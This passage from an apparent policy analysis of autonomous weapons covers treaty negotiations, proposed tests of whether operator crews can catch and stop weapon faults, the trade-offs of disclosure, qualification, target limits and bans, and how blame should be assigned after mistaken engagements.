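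Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference held that existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. By September, more than 70 states had said the expert group's elements were a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

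In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward".

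No treaty currently requires a state to show that its operators can recognize a faulty weapon. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to look for another forum. They could negotiate there without the consensus rule, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay away.

### Four questions to ask about a crew

Armed forces do not have to wait for a treaty to find out whether their operators are in control. They can ask four questions about a particular crew, with a particular weapon, in the mode it will use in combat:

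1. **What share of planted faults does the crew stop?** Examiners should include faults that the crew has never rehearsed, because practice helps mainly with familiar ones.
2. **What share of correct engagements does it wrongly stop?** Without this figure, a crew that rejects everything would get a perfect score.
3. **How long does an override take to work?** The clock should run from the first sign of the fault until the weapon actually stops. Examiners should compare the crew's slower attempts, not just its average, with the time available.
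4. **How long does the crew stay this good?** Examiners should return without notice after one, three and six months, and count only the first attempt.

A crew that stops all 14 of 14 planted faults shows, with 95 percent confidence, that it can stop more than 80 percent of faults like those. If it misses one, it needs 22 trials to show the same. Checking for mistaken overrides takes another 600 or so correct engagements, so a test with 14 faults involves about 614 decisions, and only one in 44 is a fault. At two minutes each, the decisions would take about 20 hours in a simulator, which a unit could spread over several weeks.

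No single pass mark would suit every weapon, because the harm caused by a mistaken override depends on the threat. A treaty could require states to run such tests but let them set their own pass marks. States would resist publishing the scores because an enemy could use them to identify the units that are easiest to fool, but an inspector from outside the unit could see the scores in confidence.

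Planted faults can only test a crew on failures that somebody has already thought of, so a good score cannot prove that the crew would recognize a new one. Keeping some faults secret from the instructors, and adding new ones after every accident and near miss, would at least stop a unit from training only for the test.

### A unit that complies on paper

An air-defense battery could appear to satisfy the training, automation bias and deactivation clauses of the December 2025 draft without giving its crews any practice at catching a computer error. Suppose all its soldiers took a 40-hour course that included a lecture on the system's limitations and another on automation bias. Each crew then fought 20 simulated attacks in which the computer was always right, and pressed the abort button once to show that it worked. The commander then signed the certificates.

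An outside examiner now tests one of the crews twice. These figures are invented, but they follow the patterns in the experiments:

| | One week after the course | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults noticed (of 7) | 6 | 5 |
| Unfamiliar faults noticed (of 7) | 3 | 2 |
| Faults of either kind stopped in time (of 14) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct engagements wrongly stopped (of 600) | 30 | 36 |

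After four months, the crew notices half of the faults but stops only three in time, even though the certificates are still valid and the abort button still works. It also makes 12 mistaken overrides for every correct one.

The crew's errors also need different remedies. The crew noticed four faults but stopped them too late, so it needs a faster procedure or a later firing point. It never noticed five unfamiliar faults, which calls for more varied practice or a better display. Another lecture on automation bias would probably add to the 36 mistaken overrides.

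### What each proposal would fix, and its military cost

**Certification and disclosure of known failure modes.** Before a weapon enters service, testers would look for the conditions in which it fails, and the developer would have to give crews the list. Patriot crews lacked this information and trusted classifications that testers already knew were unreliable. The disclosure would also have to cover temporary faults, because USS Gettysburg's new watch could not have learned from a factory list that IFF was down that night.

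Armed forces could face delays, because every software update may require new tests and a new list of the situations that cause the weapon to make errors. An enemy would want that list, so armed forces would have to classify it, and classified documents reach crews slowly. Companies may also object. Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the UN report should require anyone to share proprietary technology or source code.

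Crews would have to pass tests like the ones above to qualify as operators, and would lose that qualification if they later failed. This would address poor diagnosis, fading skills and mistaken overrides, but it would not help a crew that has no time to act.

Testing a battalion's 12 crews four times a year, at 20 hours per test, takes 960 crew-hours, not counting training. Deciding what to do when a crew fails is harder. Taking it off duty may leave a city undefended. A commander could instead restrict the crew to semi-automatic mode, but against a mass attack that could be nearly as bad. Commanders will be able to enforce the qualification standard only if the force has spare crews.

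Limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation guard against brittleness and against orders with unforeseen consequences, and they work even when the crew is asleep. The Red Cross wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and families in the afternoon. A weapon set to attack the bus while it is carrying soldiers might strike once it is carrying families.

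A limit on the type of target depends on the weapon identifying that type correctly. In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, so a limit to military targets would have allowed the engagement. A limit on area or time does not have this weakness because it depends only on the weapon's location and the time, though jamming can interfere with the location data. The December draft also mentions limits on the number of engagements. Requiring permission after two shots would prevent a weapon from repeating the same error ten times, but would also prevent it from stopping a salvo of ten missiles.

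The enemy can use any such limit to avoid attack. If an autonomous weapon may not attack trucks, the enemy will move ammunition in trucks. In its legal position paper, the ICRC (2026) also sees a trend toward looser constraints on where such weapons may operate and what they may attack, so limits that look firm in peacetime may not last through a war.

**A ban on uses where no one could intervene** is the only one of the four aimed directly at overrides that come too late. Applied literally, it would rule out using ships' close-range guns against fast missiles, as well as drones that continue their attack after jamming cuts the link. Sailors would die without those guns, and in the open ocean with no aircraft nearby, the ban might protect nobody.

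A narrower ban is easier to justify. It would apply only where people the weapon must not attack could plausibly be in its path. A navy could use automatic fire in airspace it had good reason to think was empty, but not under an airliner route. The ban would mainly burden forces defending cities and crowded straits. They would need slower modes, more sensors or other defenses there, and might still face an attack that only automatic fire could stop.

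Armed forces could use the four test questions to choose among these proposals. If a crew has time to intervene but misses faults, disclosure and qualification are worthwhile. If even a perfect crew would intervene too late, extra training for that situation is wasted, and only limits, a ban or a more reliable weapon will help.

### Can an operator fairly be blamed?

Under an old principle in ethics and law, people are responsible for what they knew, or should have known, and could have controlled. An operator who had four seconds to stop a missile and needed 20 did not control the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, although others decided how it would work.

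With today's weapons, a computer may pick the target, but people choose the mode, the area, the crew and the date when training ends. Some philosophers' conclusion that nobody can be blamed therefore fits these weapons poorly. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its programmer nor its commander can fairly be held responsible for the choice, and that using it is therefore wrong.

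Criminal law can leave no one responsible for a mistaken attack. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake about a target usually isn't one. A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but that rule does not apply if the operator committed no crime. The December 2025 draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also says states should promote accountability by providing understandable interfaces, clear instructions, and training in what the system can and cannot do. By that logic, a state that has not provided them is in a weak position to blame the operator.

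Investigators can judge an individual's conduct with the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason recommended for accidents in general. They ask whether a comparable person with the same training and information would have done the same. They could use a simulator to check, replaying the event for ten similar crews that don't know how it ended. If eight crews make the same mistake, the problem lies in the training, the display or the rules. If only one does, the individual's conduct needs a closer look. Such a replay could have helped settle whether the tactical director whom the Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 had a realistic chance to abort.

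The test has a flaw when a whole force is badly trained, because every crew fails and nobody seems to be at fault. Responsibility then falls on those who set the standard. Commanders owe their crews a mode that fits the situation, prompt warning of known faults, and relief before they are exhausted. They should also know a crew's test results before putting it in charge of automatic fire. A commander who knowingly uses a crew that stops three faults in 14 can be asked to defend that choice.

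Designers have a duty to provide an honest account of how the weapon fails, a display that shows when it is degraded, and records detailed enough to reconstruct what the operator saw. They also have a duty to give warning when the same fault appears elsewhere, which the maker of the South African gun failed to do.

A government can compensate victims for harm caused by its weapons even if no individual deserves punishment, so victims should not have to wait until blame is settled. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

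Blaming only those higher up would also be a mistake, because operators who expect never to be held accountable have less reason to speak up. Some operators do have the time and information to do so, as the staff officers above USS Gettysburg in the chain of command did.
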